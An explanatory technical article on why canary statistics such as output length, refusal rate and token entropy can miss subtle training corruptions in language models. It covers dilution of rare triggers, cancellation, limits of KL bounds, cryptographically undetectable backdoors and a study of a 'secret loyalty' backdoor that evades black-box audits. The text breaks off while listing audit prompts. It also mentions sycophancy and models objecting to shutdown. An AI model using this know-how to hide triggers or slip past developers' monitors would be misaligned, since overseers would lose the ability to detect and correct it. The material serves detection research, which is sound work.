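# Training corruptions that leave output length, refusal rate and token entropy unchanged

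## The three statistics and the failures they may miss

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model's weights are numbers that determine how probable each possible next token is, and training changes them. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. For example, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through their training data, so they could test how a model's behaviour changed from pass to pass.

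Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the answers it should learn to give. Reinforcement learning uses ratings of the model's own responses instead of supplied answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them and then updates the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating is called the reward signal. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

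Either kind of training can cause a silent corruption, an unintended change in what a model has learned to do that routine monitoring does not flag. *Training with Confidence*, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, collects 88 examples of a similar problem in software engineering, errors that spoiled training runs without an obvious breakdown. In one, a bug made copies of the same weights diverge on different processors during the training of the language model BLOOM-176B. Loss and accuracy, the usual measures of progress, looked normal, and the developers took ten days to notice. Those errors were faults in code, hardware or settings, but a model can also learn the wrong thing when all of these work correctly.

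Developers therefore watch canary statistics, which are easily computed from a model's outputs and may signal trouble when they change suddenly. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for reinforcement learning on language models, lists response length and entropy among its essential monitoring indicators. Verma's field guide to failed training runs, *What Broke & Why* (2026), directs readers to much the same statistics when a run becomes unstable. The third statistic, refusal rate, comes from safety testing. Anyone who can query a model can count its tokens and refusals, but computing entropy requires access to the model's predicted probabilities.

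### Length, refusals and entropy

Output length is the number of tokens in a response. A developer records the mean and some percentiles over a set of prompts. The 99th percentile is the length that 99% of responses do not exceed. Percentiles matter when only a few responses fail. If every response is about 400 tokens long and 3% of them then start to loop until they hit a limit of 4,096, the mean rises to about 511, the median stays at about 400, and the 99th percentile rises to 4,096.

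Output length is better at catching endless repetition than any other gross failure. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models. Only a few percent degenerated into loops. A rule that checked only whether a response had reached the token limit separated these from healthy responses almost perfectly, partly because the researchers counted only loops that lasted to the limit. Some healthy responses also reach the limit, so a developer who sees many responses there still has to read a few to check for loops.

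Refusal rate is the share of prompts in a stated set that the model declines to answer, and it depends heavily on how refusals are counted. *EVOREFUSE* (2025), a paper on needless refusals, defines two versions. Prefix refusal rate is the share of prompts whose responses open with one of a list of stock refusal phrases, and classifier refusal rate is the share whose responses a trained classifier labels as refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran 7,664 prompts through six commercial models and compared phrase matching with the agreed verdict of two judge models. For GPT-5 mini, phrase matching gave 32.8% and the judges 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Phrase matching undercounted refusals by Claude Opus 5, giving 7.0% where the judges gave 11.5%, because that model words its refusals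 conversationally.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching, citing a comparison in which it came close to the judgement of three human annotators and noting that anyone can reproduce the method. The paper concedes that phrase matching undercounts refusals by a model without instruction training, which does not yet use the standard phrases. This is a problem for comparing checkpoints, because an update that changes only the wording of refusals can change the measured rate while the model declines exactly the same prompts.

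What counts as a refusal also varies. *RefusalBench* (2026) counts indirect refusals and non-responsive answers along with direct ones in its main runs, but leaves out the non-responsive ones in a side analysis where its judges proved unreliable. In commercial systems, a filter in front of the model may also stop a request before any answer appears. Jordan recorded 794 such blocks for Opus 5 and 790 refusals that the model itself wrote. A developer who wants to know what training did to the weights needs to count only the refusals the model wrote.

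The refusal rate also depends on the choice of prompts. Jordan's six models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, and between 59.7% and 98.4% of the requests in three harmful sets. Refusal rate is the obvious check for blanket refusal, but it shows that failure clearly only on harmless prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 already refused 98.4% of one harmful set, so if it refused everything, its rate there would rise by 1.6 points, while its rate on XSTest would rise from 1.6% to 100%.

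Token entropy is the model's average uncertainty about the next token. At position $t$ the model assigns a probability $p_t(v)$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the entropy at that position is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

With natural logarithms, $H_t$ is measured in nats. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, $H_t$ is 0.69; if it gives one of them 99% and the other 1%, $H_t$ is 0.06. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) averages $H_t$ over the $T$ tokens of a response, $\bar{H} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$, and *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages again over all prompts in a data set. In the second definition, the model itself generates the responses, so two checkpoints that write different answers have their entropy measured on different text.

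A model that has collapsed to a few stock phrases puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step, so its entropy falls towards zero. *CE-GPPO* (2025) describes entropy collapse as an overly concentrated distribution that makes output less varied and performance worse. Entropy can also rise too high, which DAPO associates with gibberish and repetition, but De Negri and colleagues treat loops as text that a model produces with high confidence, and therefore at low entropy. The direction of a change in entropy is thus a poor guide to its cause, even among gross failures.

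### Setting the alarm

An alarm needs a fixed set of prompts, a reference and a threshold. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing successive versions of text classifiers, is a simple example. It stores one test set with a hash that would reveal any alteration, runs every version on that set, and flags a regression when the change exceeds a limit the developer chose beforehand. For a language model, the reference is the previous checkpoint, and the developer computes each statistic on the same prompts with the same sampling settings.

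Setting a threshold is hard because the statistics move even when nothing is wrong. Some of the movement is noise in generation. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports repeated runs of unchanged models that always chose the most probable token. This should be deterministic, but only 12% to 58% of responses were identical. Verdicts on whether the model had refused flipped in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, though the flips nearly cancelled out in the totals. Training adds more variation. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama model on the same data with five random seeds, which set the order of examples and other arbitrary details. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Sampling noise accounts for part of that gap, but a developer comparing those two models would have seen refusals differ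 by nine points even though only the training seed had changed.

De Negri and colleagues set their thresholds from a false-alarm budget, the largest share of healthy responses that may trigger an alarm. The same rule works for whole updates. Let $U$ be the set of past updates that the developer regards as ordinary, $\Delta_u$ the change in the statistic at update $u$, and $\beta$ the budget. The threshold is then

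$$\tau(\beta) = \min\{\tau : |\{u \in U : |\Delta_u| > \tau\}| \le \beta\,|U|\}$$

With a budget of 5%, two of 40 past updates may exceed the threshold, but if there are only five past updates, none may, so the threshold becomes the largest change so far. Short histories are realistic, since OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT. If one of five past updates was corrupt, it has widened the band for every update after it.

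*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) adds two further safeguards. One is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. The other is a matched benign control, a model trained the same way on the same prompts but with harmless answers. Kaplan's main model, Qwen3.5-9B, refused 87.1% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, 78.6% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, and 62.3% after the same training with subtly harmful advice. About 8.5 points of the almost 25-point drop therefore also appeared with harmless training, although the test was small enough that those 8.5 points may be noise.

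Kaplan also reports the minimum detectable drift, which is the smallest change that a test at the usual 5% level would detect four times out of five. It equals 2.8 standard errors, and with 35 harmful requests it came to between 11 and 23 points, depending on the comparison. Halving it takes four times as many requests. More requests reduce only sampling noise, so they would not remove the gap that Fraser and colleagues found between seeds.

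### Five failures

All of this suits gross failures, which move a statistic far beyond its usual range. Five subtler ones are in question here.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger or meets a particular condition. A narrow backdoor has a trigger so rare that an ordinary set of test prompts probably won't include it.

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that appears on unrelated prompts after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow task. Kaplan recounts the case that gave it its name, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and it then answered unrelated questions by asserting that AI should enslave humanity.

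Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. A more sycophantic model can do more than compliment users. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 also validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

A targeted shift of persona or values changes one trait in the character a model presents, or one of the priorities it acts on, but leaves its skills largely unchanged. For example, a model might begin to object when its operator wants to stop or modify it, one of the dispositions Kaplan's questions test for.

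A reward sign error makes training reward what it should penalise. It might affect only rare inputs, such as those in one language or those that call for one answer format. Because reinforcement learning makes higher-rated responses more likely, the model would learn to give bad answers on those inputs while improving on all the others.

### Three ways to miss a failure

A developer who watches only output length, refusal rate and token entropy can miss any of these failures. The statistics may not change, may change less than they do in an ordinary update, or may change in a way the developer takes to be intended or harmless.

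A statistic may stay the same because it doesn't measure what changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures drift between versions as the probability that a request leads to a different type of outcome, such as answering or abstaining, under the new version than under the old. The paper acknowledges that this measure cannot detect a change in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same. Refusal rate has the same limit, and because it is an average, it also misses changes that cancel out. If the new checkpoint refuses ten prompts that the old one answered and answers ten that the old one refused, the refusal rate is unchanged, whereas the RADE measure counts all twenty. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that a monitor centred on the model's own entropy cannot react to a token about which the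 model is confident, whether the token is right or disastrously wrong. If the old checkpoint confidently gave a correct answer and the new one gives a false answer of the same length with equal confidence, all three statistics are unchanged.

A corruption that moves a statistic within its ordinary range is harder to rule out, because the change looks like noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed. The average length of the model's written reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words, while accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points. A corruption that shortened the reasoning by ten words would fall within that range, and a developer who judged the runs by length would have thought them much more alike than they were. Refusal rates have the same problem. In Kaplan's figures, harmless fine-tuning can lower the refusal rate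 by 8.5 points, so an alarm set to allow for that drop would also miss a five-point drop caused by a corruption.

The remaining possibility is that a statistic clearly moves but the change has a reasonable explanation, as often happens in reinforcement learning. DAPO interprets growing length as room for more complex reasoning. *No Free Lunch* (2025), on training with automatically checkable rewards, states that performance rises as entropy falls and cites an empirical formula for it, $R = -a\exp(H) + b$, where $R$ is performance and $H$ is entropy. Yet *ReAPO* (2026), which proposes a different training method, presents entropy that stays higher than under a standard method as consistent with its improving accuracy. A developer can therefore cite a precedent for treating either higher or lower entropy as a good sign. *ReAPO* also reports that a sharp late rise in response length on one model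 coincided with falling scores on validation problems, and it declines to infer a cause from those curves. Those validation scores at least made the decline visible, whereas OpenAI had no equivalent measure of sycophancy when it launched its April 2025 update despite the doubts of some of its own testers.

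## Statistical theory: how behaviour can change while averages stay still

An average over many prompts can hide a drastic change in the answers to a few of them. Suppose a corruption lengthens the answers to a fraction $q$ of prompts by $d$ tokens each and leaves every other answer alone. Let answer lengths have a standard deviation of $s$ tokens, and let each checkpoint give $n$ independent answers. The change in mean length, and its standard error (the typical size of a difference that arises by chance), are

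$$\Delta = q\,d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If a backdoor's trigger occurs in a fraction $q$ = 1/10,000 of prompts and adds $d$ = 300 tokens to the answer, the mean answer length rises by 0.03 tokens. With $n$ = 10,000 answers per checkpoint and a standard deviation of $s$ = 250 tokens, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is 3.5 tokens, more than a hundred times the shift. For the shift to equal three standard errors, $n$ must reach $18s^2/(qd)^2$, or about 1.25 billion answers per checkpoint. Even then, an alarm set at three standard errors would go off only about half the time, because noise shrinks the measured difference as often as it enlarges it.

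A random sample of 10,000 prompts contains one trigger on average, and about 37% of such samples contain none. The backdoor never fires in those samples, so no statistic computed on the answers could reveal it.

The formula treats the two checkpoints' answers as independent, so it overstates the number of answers needed when both checkpoints get the same prompts. Some prompts call for long answers from any model, and subtracting the lengths prompt by prompt removes that part of the variation. If the paired lengths have a correlation of 0.9, the requirement falls tenfold, to 125 million answers, which is still far more than anyone would generate for a routine check.

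The same arithmetic applies to refusal rate. If a refusal counts as 1 and an answer as 0, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.14 at a refusal rate of 2%. With 10,000 prompts per checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 percentage points. A trigger lowers the refusal rate most if it appears only in requests the old checkpoint always refused and makes the new one comply with all of them. If one prompt in 10,000 contains such a trigger, the rate falls by 0.01 points, and detecting the change at three standard errors takes about 35 million prompts per checkpoint. If the trigger instead appears in ordinary prompts, of which the old checkpoint refused only 2%, the rate falls by at most 0.0002 points, and detection takes at least 88 billion. For entropy, if a trigger of the same frequency moves an answer's mean entropy by one standard deviation, detection takes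 1.8 billion answers per checkpoint.

Published safety tests are too small even for much easier comparisons. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers two models that produce harmful output 1% and 0.5% of the time. The difference of half a percentage point is 50 times the shift in the most visible refusal case above. A two-sided test needs about 4,670 prompts per model to detect this difference 80% of the time. With the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely cited set, the test would detect it only 22.6% of the time.

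Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, as with Kaplan's minimum detectable drift. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives an example in which nine runs of each agent, with typical variation between runs, are enough to detect a two-point difference in success rate. The same formula gives 36 runs for a one-point difference.

### Reversal and cancellation

Dilution hides only rare failures. But a corruption can also change the answer to every prompt and leave the averages unchanged, provided the new answers have the same form as the old ones.

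Suppose a model is asked whether two medicines are safe together and answers "yes" or "no". The correct answer is "no". The old checkpoint gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" 0.1, and the corruption swaps these probabilities. The answer is still one word long, and neither word is a refusal. The entropy is 0.325 nats before and after the swap, because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which token has which. For the same reason, reshuffling the probabilities over a larger vocabulary also leaves entropy unchanged.

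Real training is unlikely to produce such an exact swap. A model that has learned wrong answers may be more or less sure of them than it was of the right ones, and if it explains its answer after the first word, the explanation can also change length and entropy. The example proves that a complete reversal can leave all three statistics unchanged, but not how often training comes close to this.

Cancellation needs no such symmetry within an answer. If a test set covers several domains, and domain $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the prompts, the overall change in refusal rate is

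$$\Delta = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k$$

This sum can be zero even when none of its terms is zero. Suppose half of 10,000 prompts are about medicine and half are about computer security. An update raises medical refusals from 1% to 3% and lowers security refusals from 3% to 1%, so the overall rate stays at 2%. Generating more answers only makes the 2% estimate more precise, but measuring each half separately shows shifts of about seven standard errors.

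*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a measured example, though for accuracy rather than refusals. A pilot test ran two compressed models on 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Churn, the share of problems that only one of the compressed and original models answered correctly, was 25% for one compressed model and 22% for the other. Neither showed a significant change in overall accuracy. The reported significance levels are consistent with 27 answers changing in one direction and 23 in the other for the first model, and 23 and 21 for the second. By the paper's calculation, detecting net changes this small would have taken 4,923 and 17,347 problems respectively, whereas comparing the answers one by one revealed the churn with only 200. The pilot was small and used public checkpoints with partly undocumented settings, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence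 about compression in general.

### What a small KL divergence guarantees

The swapped yes and no escape notice because entropy summarises each checkpoint separately. KL divergence compares the two directly. If $P$ is the old checkpoint's distribution over possible outputs and $Q$ the new one's, then

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the probabilities of two outcomes, 0.9 and 0.1, gives a divergence of $0.8\ln 9$, or 1.76 nats, but leaves the entropy unchanged.

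Here $y$ can be a single token or a whole answer. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, define the divergence over whole strings and break it into one term per token. A language model builds the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\sum_t D\big(P(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

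Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and the average is over answers that the old checkpoint writes. An average of 0.004 nats per token therefore adds up to 1.2 nats over a 300-token answer. The 0.004 figure is realistic, since Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured 0.0019 to 0.0043 on ordinary conversations for models they had trained to secretly favour one politician. They averaged over the tokens of existing conversations instead of each model's own answers, so multiplying their figure by 300 is only illustrative.

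Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a limit on how far behaviour can differ. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The event can be anything about the output, such as "the answer is a refusal" or "the answer exceeds 400 tokens". The inequality is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

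For one token at 0.004 nats, the limit is 0.045, so no event concerning that token can change in probability by more than 4.5 percentage points. For the 300-token answer the limit is 0.77, which rules out very little. At 500 tokens the divergence reaches 2 nats and the limit reaches 1, which every pair of distributions satisfies anyway. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists an alternative, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, that never becomes completely empty:

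$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{1-e^{-D(P\,\|\,Q)}}$$

It gives 0.84 at 300 tokens, which is weaker than Pinsker's limit, and 0.93 at 500.

A KL of 1.2 nats over a 300-token answer is just enough for the refusal rate to jump from 2% to 73%. The first token can determine whether the model refuses or answers, so all 1.2 nats can fall there while the other 299 tokens contribute nothing. The average is then 0.004 nats per token. Averaging over tokens therefore dilutes a decisive token in the same way that averaging over prompts dilutes a rare trigger. The yes/no swap would also average less than 0.006 nats per token if a long and otherwise unchanged explanation followed it. A developer who sees a small per-token KL still has to measure length and refusals, because either could have changed a lot.

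The same 1.2 nats can also accommodate a large change that leaves the three statistics flat. One simple way to change a model's behaviour is to draw $n$ answers and keep the one that some score ranks highest. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this moves the distribution by at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

nats. For $n=8$ the limit is 1.20. The chosen answer can beat a single ordinary answer up to 8 times out of 9. A checkpoint that always gave the most flattering of eight possible answers would thus fit within 1.2 nats, and if flattery had no connection with length, its mean length would not change.

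That result measures the divergence of the new model from the old, $D(Q\,\|\,P)$. Lamerton and Roger used the other direction, $D(P\,\|\,Q)$, for which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper limit of $n-1-\ln n$, or 4.9 nats for $n=8$. Under that limit, choosing the best of $n$ answers is guaranteed to stay within 1.2 nats only up to $n=3$. Because KL divergence is not symmetric, reports of a small KL figure need to state its direction.

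Measuring the divergence adds its own error, because developers can't sum over all possible answers and must estimate it from samples. Amini and colleagues show that the simplest estimate is noisy enough to be negative, although the true divergence never is. They instead sample only the text so far and compute the divergence over the next token exactly, which never increases the variance. This doesn't help with a rare trigger, because the samples must still contain it.

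### More samples, percentiles and slices

Sampling more answers helps detect a corruption that shifts an average slightly, but not one that works by exact cancellation or reversal, because the average doesn't shift. Rare triggers also take many answers to detect. The choice of prompt can matter more than the number of answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proves that for small changes to the weights, the success of the best possible test depends on a signal-to-noise ratio that varies from prompt to prompt.

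A percentile can reveal a rare failure only if it is extreme enough. If a corruption changes one answer in 10,000, the new 99th percentile of output length must lie between the old 98.99th and 99.01st percentiles, however long the altered answer is, so only the maximum or something close to it can show the change.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, worked out how much any such method can achieve. They consider $n$ measurements from a normal distribution, a small fraction of which may have moved up by the same amount. Let that fraction be $n^{-\beta}$ and the shift $\sqrt{2r\ln n}$ standard deviations. As $n$ grows, reliable detection is possible only if $r$ exceeds

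$$\rho^*(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34\\[2pt] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1\end{cases}$$

Below this boundary all methods fail, including one designed with full knowledge of the fraction and the shift. With 10,000 answers and a standard deviation of 250 tokens, the formula gives these approximate limits, next to the shift that would move a mean by three standard errors:

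| Altered answers among 10,000 | Smallest shift the best method can detect | Shift needed to move the mean by three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 290 tokens | 2,100 tokens |
| 10 | 540 tokens | 10,600 tokens |
| 1 | 1,070 tokens | 106,000 tokens |

The middle column is optimistic because it assumes that the developer knows the healthy distribution exactly and that lengths follow a normal curve. Real lengths often have a long tail of healthy answers, which can make an altered one harder to detect. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) sets out the same problem for arbitrary distributions. Still, the comparison shows how much information the mean leaves out. Donoho and Jin reach the boundary with a test that counts how many measurements exceed each of many thresholds and looks for the largest excess over the expected count. When about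 ten or fewer answers in 10,000 have changed, checking only the maximum works as well. Neither test would find the 300-token backdoor, because one answer 300 tokens longer than usual is unremarkable among 10,000.

A developer can similarly compare the whole distribution of token entropies instead of its mean. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) does this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Across 80 combinations of model and data set, the median gap was 0.10, and in some combinations even 10,000 tokens from each class did not guarantee detection. Mixing in unaltered tokens shrinks this gap by the same proportion as it shrinks a difference in means. If only one token in 10,000 came from the altered distribution, a gap of 0.10 would shrink to 0.00001, and the test would need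 tens of billions of tokens to detect it. An exact swap of yes and no leaves every token's entropy unchanged, so the whole distribution stays the same too.

Slicing (computing each statistic separately by topic, language or answer format) is the most powerful remedy when the slices isolate the affected prompts. If all the prompts with the 300-token trigger concern one topic, and that topic makes up 1% of the test set, the mean length within the topic moves by 3 tokens. For that shift to equal three standard errors, the developer needs 125,000 answers per checkpoint from that topic. If the developer can write prompts containing the trigger, 13 answers are enough. Slicing also reveals changes that cancel between domains, as in the medicine and computer security example. A sign error that affects one rare answer format would be much easier to see in a slice for that format. But it is hard to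 choose the right slices before the failure is known.

Testing every plausible slice of the data produces false alarms. Donoho and Jin retell John Tukey's story of a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and found 11 significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance alone. A developer who splits a test set into 250 topics and watches three statistics in each runs 750 tests, and would expect 37 or 38 false alarms at that level. A threshold of three standard errors would still produce about two false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% requires a threshold of about four standard errors.

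The stricter threshold is practical, but the small number of answers per topic is a bigger problem. Spreading 10,000 answers over 250 topics leaves 40 in each, so mean length in a topic has to change by about 220 tokens to reach four standard errors. At a refusal rate of 2%, a topic has fewer than one refusal on average, which makes a normal approximation unreliable. A stricter threshold also reduces only the false alarms caused by chance. Ordinary updates change answers on many topics, and only a comparison with a matched benign control can separate those changes from the effects of a corruption.

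*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a method for searching widely for differences between two models while limiting false findings. It splits the prompts for each context into two parts. A language model reads pairs of answers from one part, typically 20, and describes a possible difference between the two models in plain words, such as a change of tone. The method then tests that description on the other part, which the language model has not seen, so a pattern that arose by chance should usually disappear. This can find changes of content that length, refusal rate and entropy all miss. It would still miss a rare trigger, because 20 random pairs have only a 0.2% chance of including a prompt that occurs once in 10,000.

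### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The limits above concern how many answers a developer has and which prompts they come from. Cryptography gives a stronger limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's decision on any application by altering the application slightly. The bank wants to know whether such a key exists.

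One of their theorems covers a bank that can only query the classifier. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. One-way functions are enough to build digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The firm adds a signature checker to an honestly trained classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it sets the output if the signature is valid. Almost no ordinary input contains a valid signature, so the classifier otherwise behaves as before.

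The theorem holds for every training procedure in its setting. Even someone who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one cannot find an input on which they differ in any feasible amount of time. So no average over a feasible number of queries will reveal the backdoor. Averaging over slices of the inputs fails too, because nobody without the key can write an input for the right slice. Seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

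The other main theorem holds even if the bank can inspect all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fixes the first layer of a small network at random and trains only the output layer. The firm follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data but draws the random first layer from a distribution with a hidden direction. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every feature, which flips the decision. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can tell this network from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, under a different hardness assumption. These backdoors are easier to copy than the signature kind because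 anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

Both theorems concern classifiers and similar predictors, which output a label or a single number, and both assume that someone builds the backdoor deliberately. They don't show that today's language models contain backdoors of this kind, or that ordinary training could create one by accident. The signature construction does not hide its checker, so a developer who reads the weights might find it, but that would not reveal an input that triggers it. The random-feature construction depends on a first layer that training never changes, whereas language models are trained by gradient descent on all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a random-feature backdoor could survive such training, but they show that the signature backdoor can be made to survive it.

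Language-model backdoors usually enter through poisoned training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning cannot give the attacker the same protection. If the model learns the secret rule for which inputs are triggers only from the labels on training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

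Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem. However, the proof assumes the defender has a representative set of inputs already labelled as triggers or harmless. Kaneko notes that reconstructing a rule differs from detecting a backdoor, and that an attacker can make trigger examples hard to obtain. A developer who watches three averages and doesn't suspect a backdoor has no such examples.

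## Experiments with hidden triggers

Researchers can test how hard a backdoor is to detect by deliberately training one into a model and measuring the model on prompts without the trigger. They call a model corrupted for study a model organism. Because they know the trigger, they can compare the model's behavior on prompts with and without it, which a developer who only suspects a backdoor cannot do.

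A developer who misses a backdoor at one checkpoint cannot count on later training to remove it. As Lamerton and Roger recount, Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors can persist through safety training. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. Souly and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data are enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion parameters. Because the required number hardly grows, poisoned documents make up a smaller share of larger training sets.

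### Secret loyalties

A conventional backdoor makes a model produce a fixed output, called the payload, in response to a fixed trigger. Lamerton and Roger gave their models a more flexible backdoor, which they call a narrow secret loyalty. The model encourages violence or sabotage if a conversation shows that the user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would benefit one particular politician. No set phrase triggers this, and the model's wording differs each time. In every other conversation, the model should behave like a normal assistant.

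The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. Some of these showed the model's loyalty to a particular politician. The others were counterexamples, in which the model refused a user who had no extreme intent or favoured a different politician. The researchers also trained a fourth model, with 7 billion parameters, without counterexamples, and three more of that size on data in which ordinary conversations greatly outnumbered the poisoned ones.

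The test conversations came from Grok-4, which had not written any of the training data, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the loyalty appeared in each one. In the table below, activation is how often the loyalty appeared in conversations that met the condition, and selectivity is how often it did not appear in conversations that failed to meet it. The last column gives the KL divergence from the original model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

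| Model | Activation | Selectivity without extreme intent for the politician | Selectivity with another politician | KL on ordinary chat (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 0.0019 |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0043 |
| 32B | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.0040 |
| 7B, no counterexamples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% | 0.0052 |
| 7B, 12.5% poisoned data | 61.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.0206 |
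| 7B, 6.25% poisoned data | 64.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0238 |
| 7B, 3.125% poisoned data | 55.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.0239 |

The activation rates are probably a little too high. Lamerton and Roger checked 14 of the judge's positive verdicts on conversations that met the condition and disagreed with two. If that error rate held throughout, a reported rate of 70% would actually be about 60%.

KL on ordinary chat poorly predicted how the models behaved elsewhere. The model trained without counterexamples showed the loyalty in 19% of conversations about other politicians and in 39% of those in which an extreme user opposed the favoured politician, but its KL was 0.0052 nats, only slightly above the 0.0043 of the selective model of the same size. The three models trained on diluted data were at least as selective as that selective model and activated less often, but their KL was about five times as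 high. The extra divergence may come from more training, because diluting the poison meant adding large amounts of ordinary conversation. The study compared its models only with the original Qwen models, not with a matched benign control, which would have shown how much divergence harmless training causes.

The main models' low KL was also partly due to their training, which penalised divergence from the original model on WildChat conversations. Lamerton and Roger then measured divergence on other conversations from the same collection. The result shows that a model can learn a harmful conditional behaviour and stay very close to the original on ordinary chat, but not that this happens without the penalty. An attacker who can only slip poisoned examples into another developer's data cannot add such a penalty to the training objective, and nobody would add one to hide an accidental corruption.

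The study does not report output length, refusal rate or token entropy on ordinary chat. A small KL per token makes a large change in entropy less likely, but length and refusals could still change, as the calculation for long answers showed. Refusals are especially hard to predict here because the model learned to comply when the condition held and to refuse in similar conversations when it did not.

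The loyalty itself would barely affect a standard refusal test. A set of single questions would probably contain no prompt that triggered it, because the trigger depends on what the user reveals about their views and intentions, and the conversations used to test the loyalty ran over many turns.

### What auditors found

Lamerton and Roger also tried to find the loyalty with methods far more direct than a canary statistic. They gave imaginary auditors five levels of knowledge, from the bare idea that a model may have a hidden objective up to the full details of this one. At each level they used five static techniques, which are fixed prompts that don't adapt to the model's replies:

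- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the beginning of its answer for it
- writing the beginning of a supposedly private scratchpad
- dropping the chat format, so that the model simply continues a text
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own

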